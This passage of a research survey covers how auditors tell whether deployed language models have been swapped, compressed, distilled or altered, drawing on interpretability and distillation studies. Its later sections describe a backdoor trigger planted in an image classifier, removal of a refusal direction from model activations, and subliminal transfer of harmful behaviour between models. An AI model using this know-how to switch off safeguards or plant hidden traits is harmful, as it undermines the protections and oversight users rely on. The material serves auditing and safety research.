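This method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only replies. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI had publicly recorded one of them, a redirection of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

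Both methods compare a service with its own past, so they can't find a trigger that was there from the start. They can show that something changed, but not whether the change was harmful.

### Honest variation and partial substitution

A difference from the reference model doesn't prove that a company is cheating, because honest companies also choose different temperatures, add hidden instructions and discourage repetition to different degrees. A company that is cheating can make detection harder by using the cheaper model for only some requests, a tactic that *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers. If it does this for 10% of requests, an auditor who sends 29 has a 95% chance of receiving at least one reply from the cheaper model, but still has to recognise it.

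*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adapted the rank-based test and the test by Gao and colleagues, setting the thresholds high enough to tolerate honest variation. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a 10% substitution in the main comparison.

Their own method uses the weights of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. It then picks the temperature at which the replies are about as surprising on average as expected, since honest changes in settings tend to shift all the replies together, and counts the replies that remain extreme. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. In 13 of 16 settings, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time.

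It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. With short replies, it detected this substitution in 33% or 42% of audits, depending on who served the older release. With longer replies and default settings, it never detected the older release served from the developer's own platform, and it detected only 7% of cases even when that release answered a quarter of all requests.

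### How far proofs reach

A proof can cover every input in a region, including rare ones that random tests would miss. Researchers may call two networks equivalent if their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance, or if both always give the highest score to the same answer, which is called top-1 equivalence. Neither condition implies the other. If one network scores two answers 0.51 and 0.49 and the other scores them 0.49 and 0.51, their outputs are close but they favour different answers. Two networks can also favour the same answer with very different scores.

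*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that checking top-1 equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Its tool, VeryDiff, follows a range of inputs through both networks at once. At each layer, it calculates limits on the values in each network and on the difference between them. If the final limits are too loose to settle the question, it splits the range in half and checks each half. Tracking the difference helps when checking tolerances because a pruned network, which has had some connections removed, often closely resembles the original.

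But pruning changes some answers, so top-1 equivalence rarely holds over a large range of inputs, and even a faster tool can't prove it where it doesn't hold. Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same answer only where the original network is confident. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) requires the outputs to be close on at least a chosen proportion of the inputs around a given example. This can distinguish a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%, but a rare trigger could lie among the inputs on which the outputs are allowed to differ.

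The networks in these studies are small. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) mentions two early examples that took 64-pixel images of digits as input and had 84 ReLU units in total. Li and colleagues tested their tool on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions and for classifying digits and small photographs. Large language models have billions of weights, far more than the networks these tools have handled, so auditors still have to rely on testing to judge whether two of them agree.

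## Do models with the same answers compute them the same way?

Models that give the same answers often compute them differently. Small networks can agree on every possible input and still fail in different ways when someone alters the networks. Whether their methods count as different depends partly on the level of detail at which they are compared. So far, researchers can establish only narrow claims about how large language models arrive at an answer.

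### Addition on a clock face

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. This is modular addition, in which the count returns to zero whenever it reaches a fixed limit, which on a clock is 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do it with a limit of 59, so there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. The two networks they studied closely both answer every question correctly and represent the numbers as points around circles, like the hours on a clock.

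One network seemed to use a method called Clock, which other researchers had already found in similar networks. Clock treats each number as an angle, adds the two angles and converts the sum back to a number. The network stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, so adding angles requires multiplication: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A transformer can multiply through attention, the mechanism that weighs parts of the input against each other.

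Zhong and colleagues held the attention constant in the other network, which left it no easy way to multiply. The network's method, which they call Pizza, uses the point midway between the two numbers. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoints of 10 and 3, of 11 and 2, and of 12 and 1 all lie on the same line through the centre. The midpoints of pairs with a different sum lie on a different line, so the network can find the sum from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values rather than multiplication, and ReLU units compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

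The Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, 1 and 7 add up to 8 while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is hard to add on one circle is usually easier on another.

An observer cannot tell the two networks apart from their answers alone, but can from the score each gives to the right answer, because in the Pizza network this score depends strongly on the gap between the two numbers. The difference became clearer when Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from each network. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain gaps, as the Pizza method predicts, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the gap. With three circles left, the Pizza network got 91.4% right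 and the Clock network 100%.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks at many attention strengths in between. As the strength rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Some networks used other methods. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and nobody worked out in detail how the rest did it.

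### One method or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. That algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a whole number from 0 to 90 has remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 10 fits both.

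In the trained networks, the units belonging to each circle respond to a group of numbers that lie close together on that circle and include the correct answer. Combining several circles narrows the possibilities to one number. Each circle gives only approximate information because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. As evidence, McCracken and colleagues replaced the real units with simple wave formulas, and the networks stayed just as accurate across a wide range of training settings. They compare Clock and Pizza to two versions of a search program, one that stores the places to visit in a linked list and one that uses a queue.

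Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two published networks and examined all the units for one circle together, just after the attention step, where the methods should diverge. In both networks the values formed a nearly flat disc, the shape Pizza predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result, and the team concludes that the textbook Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They found a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), in networks that keep the two inputs separate instead of adding them at the start. But they count this as part of the same family, because the disc is a flattened torus.

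These results cast doubt on the name Clock more than on the difference Zhong and colleagues measured. With one circle left, one network's errors still depended on the gap between the numbers and the other's did not. Whether the networks use the same method depends on the level of description, as it did for the two versions of Euclid's method. The shared algorithm may be enough for someone who wants to apply what they learned from one network to another, but someone who plans to cut parts out of the network needs the finer description.

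### A pair that only an internal recording can separate

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask how much evidence it takes to establish a claim about a system's inner workings. Their simplest example is a pair of systems whose units are either on or off. The first is recurrent, meaning its units feed back into one another. At each step, each of the four units reads the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on, with an error rate between 15% and 22%. The second is a feed-forward chain, in which each unit copies the one before it with an error rate of about 30%.

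The experimenter sets one unit and reads the output two steps later. In both the recurrent system and the chain, the output matches the input about 58% of the time. The signal passes through three units at once in the recurrent system and along a single path in the chain, but the experimenter can't tell the two apart from inputs and outputs at that delay, even after a billion trials. Recording one internal unit halfway through gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

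He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network of this kind has a feed-forward counterpart that matches it at that delay, though not necessarily at others. They chose these systems because one theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, a quantity that is zero in the chain and positive in the recurrent system. The result about evidence holds whether or not the theory is right.

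Partial recordings can also fail to distinguish different processes. In a five-unit network with two hidden units, recordings of any length revealed only the product of the two hidden units' reliabilities, so a reliable unit paired with an unreliable one looked the same as two moderately reliable ones. Setting one hidden unit by hand once was enough to distinguish such cases. An auditor with white-box access may therefore need to change activations as well as read them.

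### Interchange interventions

To find which parts of a trained network carry a piece of information, He and colleagues use an interchange intervention. In one of their tasks, a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The intervention has four steps.

1. Run the model on this prompt, the base.
2. Run it on a donor prompt that is identical except that Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John".
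3. Run the base prompt again, but replace the activations of a few chosen components with their activations from the donor run.
4. Check whether the model now prefers "John".

If the swap nearly always changes the answer, those components carry the information about whom to name. A circuit is a small set of components that carries out a task. He and colleagues define circuit size as the number of components in the smallest set whose swap succeeds more often than a chosen threshold, such as 90%.

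They first trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six internal units, to track whether a sequence of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate. At the 90% threshold, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

They then tested six versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on prompts like the one about Mary and John. The components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Each model has 144. OpenAI's own version needed three heads. The other five, which Stanford researchers had trained the same way but with different random seeds, needed two each. All six models got at least 98.9% of the prompts right.

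At a 95% threshold, two of the five Stanford models needed three heads instead of two. This difference is partly one of degree, because the best pairs succeeded between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time, a range that includes the stricter threshold. The best pair also had a similar position in all five models, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so a different head number doesn't by itself indicate a different method. In one of the five models, circuit size even changed during training, going from two heads to three and back over the second half while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

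### What it costs to establish a claim

A claim about a mechanism is hard to establish if a slightly different mechanism would make it false and produce nearly the same data. He and colleagues measure this with D\*, the distance from the real mechanism to the nearest one that would falsify the claim:

D\* = max_w min_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a).

Here θ is the real mechanism and θ′ is any mechanism that falsifies the claim. P_θ^a gives the probabilities of the outcomes of experiment a, and w_a is the share of trials spent on it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one trial provides for θ over θ′. The experimenter chooses the mix of experiments that works best against the alternative hardest to rule out.

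If D\* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. This is the situation of someone who sees only the inputs and outputs of the recurrent system and wants to show that it is not a chain. If D\* is positive, an experimenter who accepts a probability α of wrongly asserting the claim needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D\*

trials. The formula has the same form as the one for random testing, with D\* in place of the disagreement rate.

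For example, suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of units succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%. The nearest falsifying case is a rate of exactly 90%, so D\* = 0.94 ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.10), or about 0.0102. With α = 0.05, the experimenter needs at least 293 trials. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum rises to about 5,200. The minimum grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold. In one of the recurrent networks, the procedure that He and colleagues recommend took more trials than these minimums, about 1,300 for the larger gap and 22,500 for the smaller, because it also had to find the successful set among 42 candidates.

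The logical form of the claim also affects how many interventions an auditor needs. An auditor can show that some set of at most three heads suffices by finding one such set and testing it well, but showing that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out every smaller set. In a language model with 336 heads, He and colleagues needed 100 interventions to show that three heads were enough for naming the capitals of countries, 800 to show that no single head was enough, and 114,148 to rule out all 56,280 pairs. They needed only about two interventions per pair because most pairs fail immediately, and a pair that really succeeded 90% of the time would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time.

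Researchers more often test many candidate sets on the same batch of prompts and report whether any passes. This favours sets that did well by luck. When the best set's true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this approach wrongly reported success 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. He and colleagues' certificates never wrongly reported success in 3,600 audits of the GPT-2 models.

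### Audits of seven language models

He and colleagues then applied their method to seven more recent models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks each. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of heads and ran a pilot experiment to estimate how well those sets worked. They wrote down specific claims, with a predicted drop in performance for each, before running the real test on fresh prompts.

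He and colleagues established 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. For 89% of them, the number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted. These results show that an auditor can tell in advance which claims an experiment is likely to confirm and roughly how many interventions each will need. They don't show that nearly all claims about circuits are true, because the team registered only claims that the pilot had suggested were true and ran only those they had the resources to test.

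Models with the same accuracy again had different circuit sizes. Three Qwen2.5 models named capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two attention heads, while the smaller and larger models each needed exactly three. These counts cover only attention heads at the last position in the prompt, and only one type of prompt, so they also depend on the level of description.

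The method also works for safety mechanisms. In five of the models, He and colleagues subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, which gives a direction in the space of activations. Removing this direction cut the models' refusal rates on harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction of this kind made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The researchers needed at most 200 live queries per model to establish that refusal depended on a single direction, which they could not have learned by counting refusals.

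### Measuring whether two mechanisms match

Comparing circuits one claim at a time is slow, so researchers have looked for a single score. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose one that doesn't require working out what either model is doing. They consider two explanations equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other.

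The score, called Congruity, compares the internal activations of the models and variants of each, which are made by altering components that play no part in the task. The score is 0 if variants of model A are always closer to A than to model B, and variants of B are always closer to B than to A. It is 1 if neither model is consistently closer to its own variants.

Sun and Toneva tested this on models they had built by hand, so they knew which method each one used. Each model had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sorted the list and two counted its entries, and all the models were at least 96% accurate. Models with the same method scored high against each other. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting methods scored only 0.01 against counting methods. On prompts like the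 one about Mary and John, GPT-2 models averaged 0.73 against each other, models from the Pythia family averaged 0.92, and pairs across the two families averaged 0.13. These results agree with earlier studies of the models' circuits. Two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

The score could let an auditor study a small model in place of a large one. But the auditor first has to know which components are irrelevant to the task and choose a level of abstraction. Sun and Toneva show that definitions of equivalence go wrong if they don't specify that level.

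*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares models using only their weights. Its measure, tensor similarity, works on networks that only add and multiply, so each output is a polynomial in the inputs. Two networks score 1 exactly when their polynomials are the same up to a positive scaling factor, even if their weights differ.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to read house numbers in photographs, then continued training it to classify any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. This backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. The researchers then measured how clearly different methods separated versions of the network from before and after the change. Comparing outputs on ordinary images gave a separation score of 0.09. Tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted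 to the output for the digit 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but an auditor would already have to know the trigger to do this.

Tensor similarity helps more with the problem of rare triggers than with determining whether two models use the same method. It would give the earlier pair of procedures, 2(n + 5) and 2n + 10, a score of 1 because they are the same polynomial. It could still help researchers compare methods if they applied it to matching parts of two networks. Most leading models contain operations that are not polynomials, so the measure does not yet work on them.

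### Several explanations for one network

All of this assumes that a network has a method for the auditor to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show that several incompatible explanations of the same network can meet the usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced the answers perfectly on their own, and the researchers could interpret a single circuit as several different arrangements of logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms, and the results of interventions on the network matched both perfectly.

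Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they concern the same behaviour, simplify it in the same way, and still give different algorithms or locations, so differences in level of description don't account for the incompatibility.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simpler example. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. If a researcher switches off one unit, the other still gives the right output every time. A and B are therefore equally good explanations, and asking for the smallest circuit doesn't help because each has one unit. Two auditors could examine the same network, report different circuits, and wrongly conclude that they had seen different models. A researcher can settle this case by forcing B on when the input is off. The output turns on, which an explanation that mentions only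 A can't account for. In larger networks, nobody knows in general which interventions would be enough.

The problem extends beyond toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some very different ones produce almost the same final signal. If the right answer leads by a large enough margin, these circuits all give that answer.

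Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures were functionally interchangeable, so the variety may be harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for circuits produced by varying seven reasonable choices by the analyst. It considers explanations that companies file with regulators, where an analyst could try many choices and submit the most convenient result. How much the variety matters may depend partly on the question put to the model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

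Some claims hold even if a network has many circuits. "Some set of at most three heads suffices" remains true however many such sets exist, so most of the claims that He and colleagues certified don't require a unique explanation. Another reply is to reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) does. It would judge explanations by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar standard as one option.

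### When a different method matters for safety

A safety auditor also needs to predict a model's behavior and intervene on it. Apart from resource use and side effects, a difference in method matters if it leads two models to behave differently on untested inputs or after someone modifies them.

The evidence is strongest for cases where models are modified. The two modular addition networks were tested on every possible input, yet they made different errors after the same cut. Companies routinely quantise, fine-tune or otherwise modify language models. Models with equal scores and different circuits could plausibly respond differently to such changes, but He and colleagues did not test this. Their refusal experiment shows that anyone who can edit a model's activations can switch off a safeguard that looks reliable from outside. However, all five models had this weakness, so the experiment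 does not show a difference between them.

There is less evidence about new inputs. He and colleagues checked their circuits on fresh prompts, but only of the same type they had used to find the circuits. The house-number network behaved differently on stamped images, but only because the researchers had trained it to. To test the inference directly, researchers could take two language models that give the same answers through different circuits, predict from the circuits which new prompts will produce different answers, and run both models on those prompts.

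## What does a model copied from another's outputs inherit?

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This process, called distillation, is usually meant to produce a small model that does nearly as well as a large one and costs less to run. Researchers can also use it to deliberately create pairs of models with similar outputs, then look for what else the two share. A student can match its teacher's outputs almost perfectly and still keep an ability that the teacher never had. It can also pick up its teacher's preferences from data that seems unrelated to them.

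### How a student learns from a teacher

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for the probability it gives to the right answer. Distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for all the answers. Suppose a question has three options, and the teacher gives A 70%, B 20% and C 10%. If the student's probabilities are q_A, q_B and q_C, the distillation loss is

−(0.7 ln q_A + 0.2 ln q_B + 0.1 ln q_C),

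and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. A student that gives exactly the teacher's probabilities has a loss of 0.802, the lowest possible. A student that gives A 70%, B 10% and C 20% has a loss of 0.871. The excess, 0.069, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. If A is correct and training uses only that fact, both students have the same loss, −ln 0.7 or about 0.357, so nothing pushes the second one towards the teacher's view of B and C.

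Developers can give the unlikely options more influence by raising the temperature, τ, which divides the models' scores before they become probabilities. At τ = 2, the teacher's 70%, 20% and 10% become about 52%, 28% and 20%. The full loss, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2015, is

L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_distil, with L_distil = −τ² Σ_j p_j ln q_j.

Here p_j and q_j are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature τ, and α sets how much the correct answers count. For a language model, the options are all the tokens in the vocabulary.

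A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can train the student on text the teacher writes, treating each token as the right answer. If the teacher samples at a temperature of 1, the average loss is the same as when training on the probabilities directly, because a token with a 70% probability turns up in about 70% of the samples.

### Students that could match their teachers but don't

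Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distinguish a student's fidelity (how closely it matches the teacher's predictions) from its accuracy on new examples. When they distilled a small network for reading handwritten digits into another with the same architecture, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images. They then distilled a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The teacher and student again had the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible, but they agreed on fewer than 80% of test images. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only if the student doesn't match the teacher exactly.

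The students matched their teachers poorly mainly because training got stuck. In a simpler version of the experiment, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the images used for distillation after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues also started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's finished weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, the students still matched poorly. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training made no difference to agreement on test images, which was about 77% either way.

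Language models show a similar gap between accuracy and fidelity to the teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Qwen and Llama models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smallest students' average performance by up to 10%, but on mathematics, better students did not reliably agree more with their teachers. Good students also didn't necessarily reproduce their teachers' reasoning. The study compared reasoning using BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, so the same argument in different wording would score as different. Even so, an auditor who has tested a teacher can't assume that the results hold for a student just because the student scores equally well.

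### What a smaller model keeps of the method

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, examined the internals of GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers and about two-thirds of the parameters. They gave both models prompts such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2.", continued to a fourth item, to test whether they produced the next number. They measured each model's lead, its score for the right number minus its score for the last number already in the list. GPT-2's average lead was 6.12, which makes the right number about 450 times as likely as the earlier one. DistilGPT2's was 3.75, which makes it about 43 times as likely.

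To find each model's circuit, Haskins and Adams replaced the activations of one component at a time with averages from scrambled prompts. They kept a component in the circuit if replacing it cut the lead by at least 20%, then tested the connections between components the same way. Each model kept about 80% of its lead with everything outside the circuit disabled, but slightly favored the wrong number when the circuit itself was disabled.

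The student, DistilGPT2, merged some of the functions of its teacher, GPT-2, and dropped others. In GPT-2, two of the blocks that process each position separately help compute the next number, while in DistilGPT2 a single block does both jobs. DistilGPT2 has no counterpart to a GPT-2 attention head that picks out repeated items. It also lost a block that pushed GPT-2 towards repeating the last number, so in this case the student's method is cleaner than the teacher's.

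The student also depended much more on single heads:

| What the disabled head does | Fall in GPT-2's lead | Fall in DistilGPT2's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers in the prompt | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the end of the prompt | 42% | 73% |
| Finds the number to count on from | 35% | 78% |

Some of this is expected from DistilGPT2's smaller size, since a model with fewer heads has fewer backups. DistilGPT2 is also a weaker model. On prompts like the one about Mary and John, it slightly preferred the wrong name on average, while GPT-2 clearly preferred the right one, so the two models are not a clean example of the same answers from different methods.

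A larger pair, Llama-3.1-8B and its student Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, comes closer. The student's developers made it by removing layers from the teacher and then distilling. On 100 number prompts, the student's lead was slightly larger than the teacher's (3.9 against 3.5), but disabling a component did about 2.6 times as much damage to the student on average. Haskins and Adams's experiments support the claim that such students break more easily when someone disables part of them. They also expect these students to be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but the experiments don't establish that.

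A developer who wants the student to copy the teacher's method as well as its answers can add a term for this to the training loss. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) paired attention heads in a Llama student with heads in the teacher's known circuit, matching heads whose removal had a similar effect on each model's performance. The added term penalises a student head for grouping inputs differently from its partner. On a task that involved remembering which object is in which box, a student with 3 billion parameters started at 72% accuracy. It reached 78% by learning from outputs alone and 82% with the extra term, while the teacher scored 85%. When the heads were paired at random, accuracy fell to 63%. This technique requires access to the teacher's internals, a circuit that someone has already found, and a student that can already do the task to some extent.

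### Two students of a teacher that never saw Korean

The students described so far differ from their teachers in both their answers and their methods. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, came much closer to identical outputs. They studied unlearning, which means removing an ability from a trained model, and asked whether a model that behaves exactly as if it had never learned something has really lost it. Their experiment with languages had four steps.

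1. They trained a bilingual model with 100 million parameters on about a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean.
2. They trained a model with the same architecture on English only. This was the teacher, and its outputs are what perfect unlearning of Korean should produce.
3. They trained two students to match the teacher's probabilities on both English and Korean text. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other started from random weights. In both cases the divergence from the teacher fell close to zero.
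4. They trained the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, and tracked how quickly each one improved. They repeated this with ten learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights, and compared the best results at each point.

After the third step, the student that had once been trained on Korean predicted Korean text about as badly as the teacher, which had never been trained on any. In the fourth step, that student relearned Korean much faster than the other two models learned it. The student that started from random weights learned at nearly the same speed as the teacher. This ordering was the same at every learning rate.

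The two students had the same teacher, text and loss, so their starting weights explain the difference. Imitating the teacher changed the bilingual model's weights enough to suppress its Korean, but they still held much of what it had learned. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 300 million parameters that learned arithmetic. The teacher had learned only addition and subtraction, and one of the students had previously learned multiplication and division as well. As in the first experiment, that student relearned what had been suppressed much faster than the other student learned it.

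This is the clearest case of two models with nearly the same outputs and different latent abilities. Even when their divergence on ordinary text is close to zero, their probabilities can differ slightly, and differ more on unusual prompts. An auditor who could see exact probabilities might well tell the two students apart, just as Chauvin and colleagues detected single steps of fine-tuning from the response to one letter. But a small shift in probability would not show which student could quickly recover its Korean. Auditors can test for that by training both students further.

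The difference matters most when outsiders can train the model, for example because the developer has published its weights. Someone trying to recover a dangerous ability would need much less training with the first kind of student than with the second.

### Using distillation to remove an ability

The result from the student that started from random weights suggests that developers can remove an ability more thoroughly by first suppressing it with an existing unlearning method and then distilling the suppressed model into a new network. One such unlearning method trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on the unwanted material. In the arithmetic experiment, it cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, while addition and subtraction fell from 88% to about 80%. The suppressed model relearned multiplication and division quickly. A new student distilled from it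 relearned them much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. The gain was smaller when the original suppression was poor.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. If θ stands for the suppressed model's weights and N for random noise, the damaged weights are

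(1 − α)θ + αβN.

Here α controls how much of the old model is removed, and β sets the strength of the noise. With more damage, relearning was slower and repair took more computation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation.

Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Google's published model Gemma-2-2B, using questions that stand in for knowledge of biological and cyber weapons. The method slowed relearning, but the model scored about 5% lower on a test of general knowledge, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

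### Preferences carried by lists of numbers

A student that starts from the same model as its teacher can also inherit traits that nobody can see in its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

In the main experiment, researchers told a model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that didn't fit a strict format, which left only sequences such as "285, 574, 384". They then fine-tuned a student, the original model without the instruction, on these sequences. When they asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways, it chose owls much more often than before. They also trained a control student on numbers the same model produced without the instruction, and the comparison showed that training on lists of numbers alone did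 not cause the increase.

The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and with teachers that wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. Students also inherited harmful behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then had it write out solutions to mathematics problems. A student trained only on solutions that were correct and looked harmless still became more likely to give harmful answers, while students of ordinary teachers did not. In a similar experiment with number sequences, the effect persisted even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

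The researchers read many examples and asked language models to classify them, but neither method reliably found traces of the traits in the data. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5, so the training data seemed to carry a pattern specific to one model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI built both from the same partly trained model.

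### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version of the argument shows why the topic of the data doesn't matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount d. On any input, their outputs then differ by about Jd, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. To see whether this change points towards the teacher, we can multiply it by d:

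dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. It has a component towards the teacher unless the change d makes no difference to that output. This holds whether the input is about owls or numbers. If the two models start from unrelated weights, d is large and the approximation fails.

This may also explain why Stanton and colleagues gained nothing from giving their students the teacher's initial weights. Training had changed their teachers' weights a lot, whereas a model with an added instruction or a little fine-tuning is still close to where it started.

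The theorem doesn't explain why a preference for owls in particular is passed on. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. They computed a vector for this direction by comparing average activations with and without an instruction such as "You love cats", much as He and colleagues did for refusal. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added it to a teacher that had no such instruction, the student acquired the preference. Training on the numbers also shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction.

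Adding the vector makes a model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which digits the model favours. A student from the same starting model can reproduce those digits by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. Other models represent cats by different directions, so they learn little from the same digits. This account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Among 16 animals, students tended to learn preferences for those whose vectors strongly changed the original model's answers, and never learned preferences for the four whose vectors had no effect.

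### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small correction that is added to them. A setting called the rank limits how complicated the correction can be. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. The model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, compared with 1.0% after training at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. For the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

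The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The 50.4% figure comes from tests with Qwen's default system prompt, which was also present during training. With an empty system prompt, the same students named wolves in only 12.9% of answers. For other animals, switching on the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt restored most of the effect. The default prompt therefore worked much like an unplanned trigger.

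"Artifact" may be too strong a word for subliminal learning in general. Cloud and colleagues also produced it in a small digit classifier, whose student learned to recognise digits without seeing any handwritten digits or any of the teacher's digit predictions. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found that some language models that showed no effect under the usual training did show it when only their embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, were trainable. The failures seem to come at least partly from how the student learns, and the data may contain the information even when the student doesn't learn it.

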